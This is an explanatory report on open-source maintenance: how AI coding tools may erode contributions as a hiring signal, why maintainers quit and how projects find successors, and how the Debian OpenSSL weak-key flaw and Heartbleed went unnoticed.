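Stenberg also values thanks from users. In 2026, after someone who had written a book on software bugs praised him as an inspiration, he wrote that such words gave him "energy and motivation". Niklas Merz, another maintainer, told the Open Source Initiative (2025) that small things could "relight the fire" after periods of tiresome work and little recognition. Stenberg is unusual because his project is famous and his employer pays him to run it, and he writes that he doesn't ask or expect anyone else to work as he does.

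## Will people still contribute to build a career once AI can write the code?

Some people contribute to open source partly to get a better job, and newcomers mention this reason more often than long-serving contributors do. Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that this motive helps explain why programmers give code away. Code written for a company is usually secret, so other employers cannot judge the programmer by it, but they can read contributions to a public project and see who wrote them.

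Economists call this a signal, meaning an action that takes effort or time and shows others a quality they cannot see directly. It works only if employers can see the contribution and bother to look, extra effort makes the result visibly better, and the result depends on talent, so that a less able person could not easily produce the same thing. AI tools leave the code as visible as before but make it harder to infer effort or talent from it.

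### Wages and job searches before AI coding tools

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts a widely used web server and many other projects, ranks its contributors. One accepted contribution makes someone a "developer". Colleagues who value a developer's work can promote them to "committer", and then to a project's management committee. *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) matched the wages that Apache contributors reported in late 2001 and early 2003 to the code each person had contributed since 1998. One of the researchers, Roy Fielding, was the foundation's chairman at the time of the first survey.

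Their analysis covered 147 people in the United States. They compared each person's wages across several years to remove the effect of fixed traits such as intelligence, and adjusted for whether Apache work was part of the person's paid job. Committers earned about 14% more than people with no rank, and members of management committees or higher bodies earned about 29% more. The amount of code a person had contributed made practically no difference to wages. Hann, Roberts and Slaughter (2013), in *All Are Not Equal*, followed Apache programmers for six years and estimated the largest gain at 18%.

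The sample was small, and a programmer who became more skilled or ambitious might have won both a promotion and a raise without one causing the other. Hann and colleagues suggest that rank was more closely linked to pay than volume of contributions was because employers found it hard to judge the code themselves and relied on the judgment of people who had worked with its author.

*Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) looked for the career motive in the behaviour of about 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new place between 2015 and 2021. About a third of them also changed jobs. Before the move, while the job changers were presumably looking for work, they were about 12% more active in open source than people who moved for other reasons. If a typical job lasts three years, job searches account for about 4.9% of all activity by such developers.

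Most people in this sample were occasional contributors, the typical volunteers on GitHub, and some of the increase came from people contributing for the first time. They favoured web development, data engineering and the best-paid programming languages. Other users bookmarked and copied these projects less than usual, which suggests the projects were less useful to them. People who went to large technology companies showed no increase.

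The 12% may include people who had more free time between jobs, and the 4.9% leaves out anyone who builds a reputation over many years. Even so, it seems that before AI coding tools spread, people looking for jobs did a modest share of volunteer work, and little of what they did was the upkeep that maintainers most need help with.

It is less clear how many employers look at GitHub profiles. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite a 2013 survey in which recruiting managers considered GitHub activity better evidence of technical ability and motivation than a résumé. A developer who has screened job applicants disagrees in *Why all the PRs*, writing that the best candidates stood out for their work experience and that most of the GitHub links led to homework or standard starter code. The developer adds that active, well-kept profiles were rare because they took time and experience to build.

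### A worked example of the signal failing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programmer with a good public record can expect a better job worth 20 to them. Building the record takes a skilled person time and effort worth 10. It takes an unskilled person time and effort worth 30, because they have to learn a great deal and redo most of their work. The skilled person gains 10 by contributing, while the unskilled person would lose 10. Only skilled people therefore contribute, and an employer who sees a good record can infer that its owner is skilled.

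Now suppose AI tools cut the costs to 2 and 4. The unskilled person's cost is still twice as high, but both costs are far below 20, so everyone contributes. The employer then can't tell from a good record who is skilled.

People may keep contributing even after profiles stop helping employers choose between applicants. As long as employers treat an empty profile as a bad sign, each applicant has a reason to fill one. If employers stop looking at profiles, this reason to contribute disappears. Career-driven contributions could therefore rise sharply for some time before they fall.

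Employers might also restore the signal by asking for more contributions. If they expected six times as many, the costs would be 12 for skilled applicants and 24 for the rest, and again only the skilled would find it worthwhile. But maintainers, whom the employers don't pay, would then have to spend time reviewing six pull requests from each skilled applicant instead of one.

### AI-written job applications

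The best evidence that easy AI writing can destroy a signal comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small tasks and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each letter matched the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

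Before AI writing tools became common, a cover letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the asking price by $26. Asking prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored letters took more effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. Once the tools were widespread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among letters written with the hiring website's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less effort.

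Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applicants could not use letters to show their ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both figures come from a model fitted to older data, whereas Galdin and Silbert observed the collapse in what letters predict.

A maintainer judges a pull request before accepting it, whereas only the employer judges a letter. An accepted contribution should therefore keep some of its value as a signal to employers as long as reviewers reject bad work, which depends on how carefully they review.

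### Contributions made for a résumé

Contributing does seem to have become easier, as in the example. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 80% of survey respondents agreed that AI support made them more comfortable making a first open-source contribution. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building command-line windows, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests sent to the project. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that within about a year the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. That is good for SwiftTerm's users, but a roughly right fix is now weaker evidence that its author is a good programmer.

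Several people who handle open-source contributions believe that many contributors are trying to build their résumés, and that this explains part of the rise in low-quality pull requests that *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) documents. *Why all the PRs* describes a dormant GitHub account whose owner, who did not work as a software engineer, reached 4,000 contributions in a year with AI help. Its author believes that hundreds or thousands of people are doing the same in a hard job market, and that they choose popular projects because nobody is impressed by a new project with few followers. Steve Ruiz, of the drawing tool tldraw, told LeadDev that most of the worthless AI pull requests came from misguided students, and that universities had not noticed that open-source contributions could be automated.

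Security reports can also help people build a career, since a CVE entry usually names the finder. Neil (2026), a maintainer, writes that some people who report minor flaws want an easy credit, and that the project has become more selective and sometimes refuses to issue a CVE for such flaws.

The most elaborate case concerns vLLM, a program for running large language models. According to *How a Fake vLLM PR Exposed the Risks of AI‑Generated Resume Padding*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, a training business taught customers to pick a harmless piece of vLLM's code, describe it as a bug, and have an AI tool write a convincing explanation and test plan. Customers would claim to have run the tests on expensive hardware, which reviewers could not easily check. One such change passed all 63 automated checks and was accepted by a maintainer. Other users then pointed out that the bug did not exist,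 and vLLM banned the author. This is one blogger's account of a single case, and it does not say how many customers the business had. If it is accurate, even an accepted change to a well-known project can be worthless as evidence of skill.

These are anecdotes, and maintainers can only guess at a stranger's motives. Cabunoc Mayes, writing on GitHub's blog, thinks people submit plausible code before they are ready to explain or maintain it because the tools have made that easy, not because they are acting in bad faith.

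Some evidence also suggests that differences between programmers have persisted. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) examined whether people whose packages did well before generative AI still tended to do well afterwards, and found no clear change. The main comparison covered 421 people and could have missed a small shift. It also compared time periods without measuring who used AI. If a long record of successful packages still predicts later success, employers would be wrong to ignore it, even if a list of small accepted changes has lost its value.

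None of this work measured whether employers now give less weight to open-source records. The number of programming jobs would not show this either, because companies can hire fewer programmers for reasons unrelated to how they judge applicants.

### Fewer visitors, less reward

Maintainers may lose career benefits even if employers still value their work, because fewer users may know who they are. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it, choosing the open-source packages itself. The person may never visit a package's website, report a bug or learn the maintainer's name.

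In the model, a developer first puts in the effort to write a package, then finds out how good it is, and publishes it only if the expected reward outweighs the effort of packaging and maintaining it. The reward grows with the number of users. It includes money, reputation, job opportunities and other kinds of appreciation.

AI makes existing packages easier to build on, so new ones take less work to write. But it also leads a share of users, v, to stop interacting with the project directly. Koren and colleagues assume these users give the maintainer nothing, so the average reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level.

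In one example from the model, 70% of users rely on AI. The cost of writing a package falls by about 12%, while the reward per user falls by 70%. To keep as many people developing packages as before, the reward could fall by only about 11%. With these values, the model predicts 70% fewer published packages and about 36% less total benefit to users, despite the better tools. If developers use AI but users still deal with projects directly, it predicts more development and better packages.

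Some evidence supports the assumption about lost contact. Adam Wathan created Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling websites. He reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever used it. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes later experiments by Koren's team with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the contact with users that normally sustains maintainers.

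The size of the predicted collapse is much less certain. Koren and colleagues had no direct estimate of how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so they borrowed a figure from research on video games. They also assume that each package is made by a single decision maker who responds only to the reward from users. Many unpaid maintainers write code because they enjoy the work or need the software themselves, and those reasons remain when people stop visiting the project's website. The salaries of most Linux developers don't depend on such visits either.

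The model therefore fits best where maintainers sell something to their users, as Tailwind does. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some packages have many dependents but little visibility. A volunteer who maintains such a package has less attention to lose, because hardly any of its users know who they are.

### Trust as a scarcer signal

If anyone can produce a patch, employers may come to value people whom a project has trusted for years. In *The value of open source*, Bleasel (2026) argues that open-source code was always free to copy, and that much of its value came from maintainers who had spent years on a problem. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) similarly argues that maintainers become the scarce resource when everyone can build software.

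In the worked example, AI cuts the cost of a patch to 2 or 4. It may reduce the cost of reviewing other people's changes well for two years, and answering for the mistakes, by much less. If that still costs a skilled person 10 and an unskilled person 30, long service remains a good signal of skill. Employers who paid for long service would also give people a career reason to do the review work that few enjoy.

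The Apache results are the strongest support for this argument, since employers there rewarded rank and ignored the volume of code, but they are more than 20 years old. Newer evidence concerns reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were more willing to spend time on a pull request if its author responded to them. With newcomers, they gave more weight to visible participation in the current review than to the reputation shown in a profile. Google gives similar advice to projects in its Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open source. *How to avoid, identify, and quickly sort through AI generated contributor proposals* suggests tracking each applicant's dealings with the community and focusing on the person instead of the written proposal.

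People can fake responsiveness too. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and post whatever comes back. Employers may also find it hard to judge from outside how much a project trusts a contributor. Galdin and Silbert found that reputation and the other visible facts about workers on Freelancer.com explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability, so employers who could no longer rely on the letters had little else to judge by. No study has yet shown that employers pay more for trusted reviewers since AI coding tools became common.

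Such a change would be hardest on newcomers, because they can earn a maintainer's trust only by taking up the maintainer's time. Bleasel reports that a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests altogether, so beginners have no way to start building a record with those projects.

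## Why do maintainers leave, and who takes over?

Some maintainers leave because they change jobs or have children, others because they lose interest or the work exhausts them. Many projects have nobody responsible for finding a replacement. A project that turns away strangers' pull requests saves its maintainer some work, but it will have fewer people to choose from when that maintainer leaves.

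### Quitting and burnout

In *Burnout in Open Source*, the psychologist Miranda Heath defines burnout as physical and mental exhaustion, typically linked to work. People with burnout struggle to motivate themselves, become more negative about their work and find their emotions harder to control. The risk rises when a job demands more of someone than it gives back in pay, thanks, support or freedom.

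Grams's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of the maintainers Tidelift surveyed in late 2022 had quit maintaining a project, and another 36% had considered it. The combined share was similar in the 2021 survey (59%) and the 2024 survey (60%), according to Grams's *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*.

The survey question was about quitting one project, so these figures are less alarming than they seem. In Tidelift's full report (2023), 84% of respondents maintained more than one project, and someone who dropped one package to look after five others would count as having quit. People sometimes omit this detail when they repeat the figures. For example, the *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities*, a forum post about Heath's work, gives the 2024 result as 60% who had considered leaving open source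 altogether.

Tidelift asked maintainers who had quit or considered quitting why, and let them choose several reasons. Of these maintainers, 54% said that other things in their life and work had taken priority, 51% that they had lost interest, 44% that they were burned out, and 38% that they were not paid enough to make the work worthwhile. Only 27% said that users' demands had overwhelmed them.

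The survey put this question to 58% of respondents, so the 44% who chose burnout were about a quarter of all the maintainers surveyed, or only about 70 people. The results do not separate those who left from those who only thought about it, and a tired person might reasonably tick both "burnout" and "lost interest".

Tidelift also asked this group what might have kept them. 56% chose more income, and the same share chose help finding an experienced person to share the work. The share who wanted help from another maintainer rises to 64% if it includes those who wanted someone to take over some of their projects. Some maintainers evidently think of quitting partly because they have nobody to share the work with.

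### What Heath's report can prove

Heath identified six factors that contribute to burnout in open source:

- Maintainers find it difficult to get paid, so many do a second shift after their day job.
- The workload grows as a project becomes popular.
- Maintenance is less rewarding than writing new code.
- Some users and contributors are insulting or make unreasonable demands.
- Many maintainers feel responsible for everyone who depends on the project, and believe that nobody else would do the work.
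- Some feel pressure to prove themselves, which GitHub's public counts and badges can increase.

Heath (2026) listed only the first five in the programme for an October 2026 conference. The factors can also make one another worse. In a talk earlier that year, Heath said that exhausted maintainers lose their tempers more easily, that rudeness puts newcomers off, and that the people who remain then have more to do.

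Heath reviewed academic research, analysed 57 blog posts and other community materials, and spoke to seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. Most of the materials came from white men. The software company Sentry paid for the work through its Open Source Pledge, a campaign asking companies to give money to maintainers.

Heath's materials are good evidence of how people explain their own exhaustion. But Heath chose them because they discussed burnout, so they can't show how common it is or which factor does the most harm. Heath also cites a survey in which 73% of 26,348 developers had experienced burnout at some point. That survey included closed-source work, so it doesn't show that open source is worse than an ordinary programming job.

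### Why established contributors stop

People who have stopped contributing talk more about jobs. For *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues looked for people who had made at least 100 code changes on GitHub in each of three consecutive six-month periods, then no more than five in the next. They emailed 702 of these people one open question about why they had cut back, and received 151 usable answers.

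The most common reason, which 37 people gave, was a new job that did not support open-source work. Another 25 had changed role or project, 24 had lost interest, and 23 had no time for personal reasons, often because they had married or had children. Sixteen mentioned a lack of support from their peers.

Miller and colleagues sorted the answers into 17 categories, none of which was burnout. Tidelift listed burnout as a possible answer, which may have encouraged people to choose it. But people answering Miller's survey may have been more willing to tell a stranger about a new job than about exhaustion, and those who had burned out may have ignored the email. Miller's survey also included only people who stopped suddenly, so it missed anyone who gradually stopped over several years.

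Many of the 151 probably contributed as part of a paid job. The researchers did not know who was paid, so they used working hours as a rough guide. People who worked mostly in office hours usually gave job-related reasons for leaving. Those who worked more on nights and weekends, and so were more likely to be volunteers, most often gave social reasons, which included lost interest and lack of personal time.

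Volunteers, too, are more likely to stop when they change jobs. Miller and colleagues compared 103 people who had stopped with 103 who had carried on, and searched their public CVs for jobs or courses that began or ended in the past year. In their statistical model, among people who worked mostly on nights and weekends, those with such a change were about 2.5 times as likely to stop in any given period. For the office-hours group, the model implies a ratio of about 1.4, though the sample is too small to establish that the two groups differ.

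A company that depends on an unpaid maintainer can't assume that the maintainer will stay just because they enjoy the work, since volunteers also need a job and a home life that leave them free time. If users were more polite, maintainers might burn out less, but that would do little to help someone who has lost their free time to a new baby.

Some departures do no harm. In *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024), a study of the astronomy software Astropy, 16 of 80 participants said they were still open to contributing but that the project was stable and already met their needs. Breaks are also common. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) tracked core developers' activity in 18 projects, including work other than coding. According to Nourry and colleagues, every core developer took at least one break, and 45% disengaged completely for a year or more. Those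 who left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

### Whether maintainers are getting older

Tidelift's surveys suggest that maintainers are ageing. Grams reports in *The open source maintainer community is getting grayer* that the share of maintainers under 26 fell from 25% in 2021 to 12% in the next survey and 10% in 2024. Over the same three surveys, the share aged 46 to 65 rose from 11% to 27%, then fell to 21%. In 2024, 45% had been maintainers for more than ten years and 9% for two years or less.

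The apparent ageing of maintainers in Tidelift's surveys may be largely due to a change in who was offered a free T-shirt for responding. In 2021 Tidelift offered one to respondents anywhere in the world, but in the later surveys only to those in the Americas, Europe and Australia. The share of respondents from Asia fell from 24% to 13% and then 8%. Almost all the apparent ageing happened between the first two surveys, when the offer changed, and the share aged 46 or over fell between the second and third. If the Asian respondents in 2021 were younger than the rest, the surveys would show ageing even if maintainers' ages had not changed.

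GitHub's *Who will maintain the future?* repeats the Tidelift figures without this caveat, but argues sensibly that ageing is not a problem in itself. If a 30-year-old joins a project whenever a 60-year-old retires, the average age can stay at 45 for ever, and the younger person can learn from the older ones. A project that nobody joins will end when its last maintainer leaves, at whatever age. The low share of recent maintainers in Tidelift's survey is therefore more worrying than the ages. But Tidelift found respondents for its 2022 survey through its own email lists and social media, and if it did the same in 2024, it may have missed many newcomers.

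### How often someone takes over

The best evidence on replacement comes from Avelino and colleagues' 2019 study of popular GitHub projects. Of the projects that had lost all their key developers, 128 later gained new ones and 187 did not. Those 187 were about one in ten of all the projects studied. The researchers did not record which developers were paid.

One of the projects that recovered was Satis, a tool for PHP programmers. One of its two key developers made a last change in August 2015, and the other left that December. By January 2017 a third person had done enough work to count as a key developer. This was fairly typical. In 86% of the recoveries, a single person revived the project, which then depended on one person again.

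In 52% of the recovered projects, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left, and in 41% all were newcomers. Of the recoveries, 64% came in the first year after the loss, 23% in the second and 2% in the fourth.

Avelino and colleagues emailed the new key developers, and 33 replied. Just over half of those who gave their reasons had taken on the work because they used the software themselves. Five people wanted to save the project from ending, and four were paid to contribute. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them. The most common obstacles were lack of time (seven people) and trouble getting access to the main repository (five people). In some of these access cases, nobody was there to grant it because the previous maintainer had disappeared.

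It is hard to predict which projects will find a successor. In the 2019 study, the projects that recovered were younger than those that did not (a median of three years old versus four) and had slightly fewer contributors. In the larger study by Nourry and colleagues, which included many less popular projects, those that recovered were older and had more contributors. Popularity does not guarantee a successor, since all the projects in the 2019 study were popular and some did not recover.

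### Widely used packages with nobody behind them

Both of these studies identified departures from code changes alone. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, by the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, lists more than two dozen ways a project can fail, several of which would not show up in code changes. In May 2026 Nesbitt had tried to work out how many important packages still had somebody who would respond to a problem.

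Nesbitt started with the packages that ecosyste.ms ranks as critical in 16 package managers, based on downloads and the number of projects that depend on them. This gave 8,606 packages from 5,874 repositories. For each repository, Nesbitt collected a year of code changes, problem reports and pull requests, along with the latest release, and checked whether anyone with authority over the project had responded.

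| Category | What happened in the past year | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular code changes by people, or a new release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little or no development, but someone with authority closed a report or accepted a change | 20.2% |
| Dead | The owner had formally closed the repository, or reports and pull requests arrived and nobody with authority acted | 12.1% |
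| Unknown | No activity, and nobody asked for anything | 18.9% |

The "dead" group probably undercounts unattended projects, because Nesbitt required evidence that someone had asked and got no response. Some of the "unknown" projects may have no maintainer either, but nobody will know until someone files a report. Owners had formally closed 322 of the 713 repositories in the "dead" group, which at least warns users. The other 391 still looked open. People had filed reports in 321 of these during the year, and 243 had received pull requests without accepting any.

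The most heavily used dead packages are mostly tiny JavaScript utilities, some with around 40 lines of code. A program that small has little room for flaws and may need no changes for years. It can still cause trouble if it requires an old version of another package. If that package's maintainers fix a vulnerability only in a newer version, everyone who uses the dead package may be stuck with the vulnerable version.

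Even when someone has written a fix, there may be nobody who can release it. Of the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had only one account that could publish new versions. Across the whole set, Nesbitt counted 110 published security notices that listed no fixed version. The analysis does not measure how often volunteers leave, because it did not record pay and some of these projects came from companies that had lost interest in them.

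### The end of Ingress NGINX

The Ingress NGINX project publicly announced its end after a long search for help. Its software directs incoming internet traffic to the right program in Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run programs across many servers. The developers first wrote it as an example for others, but about half of all "cloud native" environments came to rely on it, according to internal research by the monitoring company Datadog cited in Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026).

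For years, one or two people maintained Ingress NGINX after work and at weekends. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), they announced a plan in 2024 to wind the project down and build a replacement, InGate, with others. Even this warning brought in no more help, and InGate never got far enough to be usable.

In March 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Ingress NGINX that let an attacker take over an entire Kubernetes installation without logging in. Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. In November 2025, Kubernetes announced that maintenance of Ingress NGINX would stop in March 2026, after which nobody would fix new vulnerabilities.

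By then, more volunteers might not have saved the tool, because years with too few maintainers had left problems that were hard to fix. The Kubernetes project wrote that old design decisions made security flaws worse, and that maintaining the tool was no longer reasonable or even possible, regardless of resources. For example, one feature let users insert their own settings directly into the underlying web server. Many had once found this useful, but it came to be considered a serious security flaw.

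One person took an interest in Satis, which was all it needed. Repeated requests for help with Ingress NGINX brought nobody forward, even though it was far more widely used and belonged to a well-known project with its own security committee. The work involved may explain the difference. A programmer who uses a small tool can learn it in their spare time, while a new maintainer of Ingress NGINX would have taken on years of accumulated problems and responsibility for the security of a great many companies.

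Announcing the project's closure was still better for users than abandoning it without notice, because they had four months to move to another tool, though none of the alternatives was a simple replacement. Existing copies would keep working after the deadline, so a company that missed the announcement might not notice anything wrong until an attacker got in.

### Why handing over is hard

Much of what a maintainer knows is never written down. The code shows what a program does, but often not why someone chose a method or what went wrong with the alternatives they tried. Nesbitt describes projects that pass all their tests but whose remaining developers are afraid to change anything important, because the only person who understood the code has left. This is especially common in mathematical code that somebody based on a research paper ten years ago and never explained. A new maintainer can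 check a small correction to such code but would struggle to review a large change.

The maintainers who most need a successor have the least time to write this knowledge down or teach it to someone. One respondent to Tidelift's 2024 survey told Grams that "you're so busy you don't even have time to try to find co-maintainers". Maintainers could hand a project over before starting a new job, but Nesbitt thinks almost nobody does.

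An exhausted maintainer may also stay, accepting spelling corrections and occasionally replying to a report but leaving undone anything that needs real thought. Nesbitt calls this a "burnout plateau". Other people see recent activity and don't feel entitled to take over, so the project can go on like this for years.

Maintainers also have good reason not to hand a project to the first volunteer. A successor needs the power to publish code that runs on other people's computers, and a few good pull requests do not prove that someone is honest. The stranger who took over event-stream got access by asking for it, while the attacker who became a maintainer of xz-utils spent about two years earning trust. A careful maintainer would want to work with a candidate for a long time, but one who is about to leave may not have that long.

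If the maintainer has disappeared, the licence still lets anyone copy the code and continue it under a new name. Existing users will not get the new version automatically, because their tools keep downloading the package under its old name. Some developers think the right to copy the code makes the loss of a maintainer unimportant. One person who had taken over a project told Avelino and colleagues that people who needed missing features would submit them or maintain their own copy.

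Taking over the old name requires the right to publish under it on the registry. The main registries for JavaScript and Python have procedures for abandoned packages, but Nesbitt reports that these routinely take longer than starting again under a new name. Registries are reasonably cautious, since an easy procedure would also help attackers. A maintainer could avoid the problem by giving a trusted colleague publishing rights before leaving, but common open-source licences do not require this. Nearly half of the maintainers in Tidelift's late 2022 survey also had no co-maintainer.

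## How did two serious OpenSSL flaws pass review and stay hidden for about two years?

A project can also let a serious flaw through while its maintainers are still active. OpenSSL is a free code library that web servers, email programs and many other products use to encrypt internet traffic and prove a website's identity to visitors. In September 2006, the Debian distribution began shipping a changed version of OpenSSL that produced guessable encryption keys, and did not announce the problem until May 2008. At the end of 2011, OpenSSL's own developers added the flaw later known as Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014.

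Debian relies on volunteers, and OpenSSL had no full-time developers when Heartbleed became public, although employers may have paid for some of the work on both.

### How Debian's keys became guessable

A server proves its identity with a pair of keys. It shows the public key to everyone and keeps the private key secret. A program makes the pair from random numbers, so anyone who can work out those numbers can make the same private key.

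A program follows fixed rules, so it can't produce randomness by calculation alone. It has to collect data that an outsider can't predict, such as the exact timing of hardware signals. OpenSSL mixes this data into an entropy pool, a step called seeding, and calculates its random numbers from the pool. If seeding fails, the numbers still look random, but an attacker who starts with the same pool contents gets the same numbers.

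In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, was warning that OpenSSL read memory before writing anything to it. This usually indicates a bug, but OpenSSL's developers had done it deliberately. They thought the leftover contents of the memory might add a little unpredictability and could do no harm. Debian still had good reason to want the warnings gone, because a flood of them makes it hard to spot real faults in any program that uses OpenSSL.

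Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, traced the warnings to two almost identical lines that each mixed a block of memory into the pool. Removing the line in the function that hands out random numbers was harmless, but all the unpredictable data passed through the line in the seeding function.

On 1 May 2006 Roeckx quoted both lines on the openssl-dev mailing list and asked what people thought about removing them. He wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) describes two substantive replies. Someone with an openssl.org address answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A person outside the project also supported the idea, and mentioned that Valgrind gave no warnings when OpenSSL was built with its existing setting for such tools. That setting switched off only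 the harmless line, so Debian could have used it safely.

Roeckx removed both lines from Debian's copy. Cox at first read the replies as approval for this too, until a reader pointed out that the OpenSSL developer may have meant a temporary change for debugging. Cox thinks the developer probably answered without looking up which lines Roeckx was asking about. Roeckx had not named the functions containing them, and the code around each line looked much the same.

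OpenSSL keeps a running estimate of how much unpredictable data its pool holds and returns an error if the estimate is too low. The change made this safeguard against poor seeding useless, because the estimate still rose whenever a program supplied seed data, even though none of the data reached the pool.

### Counting the possible keys

The main thing that still varied was the process number, which the operating system gives to each running program. OpenSSL mixed it into the pool so that two copies of a program would not produce the same random numbers. On Debian at the time, process numbers ran from 1 to 32,767, so a program that made a key in the usual way could start from only this many different states:

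2^15 − 1 = 32,767

Machines of different designs store the process number differently, and the Debian Wiki lists three designs. With 32,767 possible process numbers for each, there are 3 × 32,767 = 98,301 possible sequences of random numbers. By comparison, a secret of 128 truly random bits has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, generated the full list of weak keys to look for on real servers. They found that the keys also depended on whether the user's home directory contained a file of saved random data and, if it did not, on the version of OpenSSL. They therefore allowed for three conditions on each of three kinds of machine, and rounded the count of possible process numbers up to 32,768. This gave 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys of each size.

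Generating such a list takes hours to days, and an attacker has to do it only once. They can then look up a server's public key to find its private key, which lets them pose as the server and, in many cases, decrypt its visitors' traffic. The flaw also affected the keys that administrators use to log in to remote computers. A weak key stayed weak when copied to a machine that had never run Debian.

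### Why nobody reported it sooner

Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the bug. The numbers from any single process still looked random, and the repetition appeared only when somebody compared different machines or runs. Without the process number, every program of the same kind would have produced the same key, and Cox thinks people would have noticed that much sooner.

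At least one user noticed duplicate keys. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account by an administrator at a marketing company. In 2007, a few months after Debian put the flawed package in its stable release, the administrator saw that more than half of the company's new Debian servers had the same key. Smaller groups shared other keys.

The administrator tried to reproduce the fault and failed. The company set up each server with a script that ran the same steps in the same order, so the program that made the key usually got the same process number. When the administrator typed extra commands to investigate, the process number changed and so did the key. The administrator eventually replaced the duplicate keys without reporting them.

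Linus's law allows for one person to notice a bug and another to explain it. Here the person who noticed the duplicates could not tell that the fault lay in Debian's OpenSSL package, and nobody who knew the random number code heard about them.

Debian's security notice, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. A reader commented on Cox's article that Bello had found the bug by accident, when he needed many prime numbers and was surprised to get so many duplicates. Cox accepted this but pointed out that the obvious way to generate primes, in a single process, would not have produced duplicates. The reader then posted a conversation from a Debian chat channel in which Bello also called the discovery an accident but gave few details. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) reports finding no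 published description of exactly when and how Bello discovered the bug.

Debian's handling of the fix also put users at risk. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that the fix appeared in a public repository five or six days before the security notice. Anyone watching the repository could have worked out the flaw before users were warned.

### Years of weak keys

Installing the corrected package did not fix keys made with the old one. Administrators had to create new keys and, for most public websites, get a new certificate, a document in which a trusted company confirms the website's public key.

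Yilek and colleagues surveyed websites daily for almost six months, starting four days after Debian's announcement. They used a list of 59,100 servers that people at the University of California, San Diego had recently contacted, so the sample consisted of websites in real use. They found weak keys on 751 servers. About 30% of the servers that were vulnerable at the start still had a weak key at the end.

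Earlier research on serious flaws had found a quick burst of repairs, with half the affected machines fixed within about 10 to 20 days. The weak Debian keys, by contrast, disappeared slowly and steadily. Some probably disappeared only because certificates expire every year or two and the owners had to get new ones. Even then, certificate companies didn't always check the keys, and in 16 cases a company renewed a certificate for the same weak key.

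Some weak keys lasted far longer. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, checked 355,055 public keys that organisations use to sign their email and found 855 weak ones. Most were copies of a single key from one email company. An attacker could have sent email with a valid signature from the addresses of affected organisations, including Cisco and Oracle. Böck suspects that many organisations set up email signing around 2007 and never changed the key.

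### A false length in a heartbeat message

Heartbleed also exposed private keys, but through a mistake in OpenSSL's own code. A heartbeat message lets a computer check that the machine at the other end of an encrypted connection is still there. The sender includes a short piece of data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back.

If a visitor's computer sends a website's server the word "apple" and gives its length as 5, the server returns "apple". An attacker could send the same word but give the length as 5,000. The flawed version of OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the size of the message, so it would copy the five letters and the next 4,995 bytes of the server's memory, and send everything to the attacker.

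Apart from some padding at the end of the attacker's own message, those bytes could hold anything the program had recently handled, such as another visitor's password, part of a private message or the server's private key. The two-byte length field has a maximum value of 65,535, which limited each reply to about 64 kilobytes, but an attacker could send more requests. The fix was a simple check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length is greater than the length of its data.

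OpenSSL's record of the change lists a reviewer as well as the programmer who submitted it, so at least one other person had approved the code. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) nevertheless says that a code review would probably have found the flaw. A more thorough review might have, but the fault was a missing line, and to notice it the reviewer had to think of a sender who gives a false length. Messages with correct lengths got the right reply, so neither normal use nor tests with such messages would have revealed the flaw.

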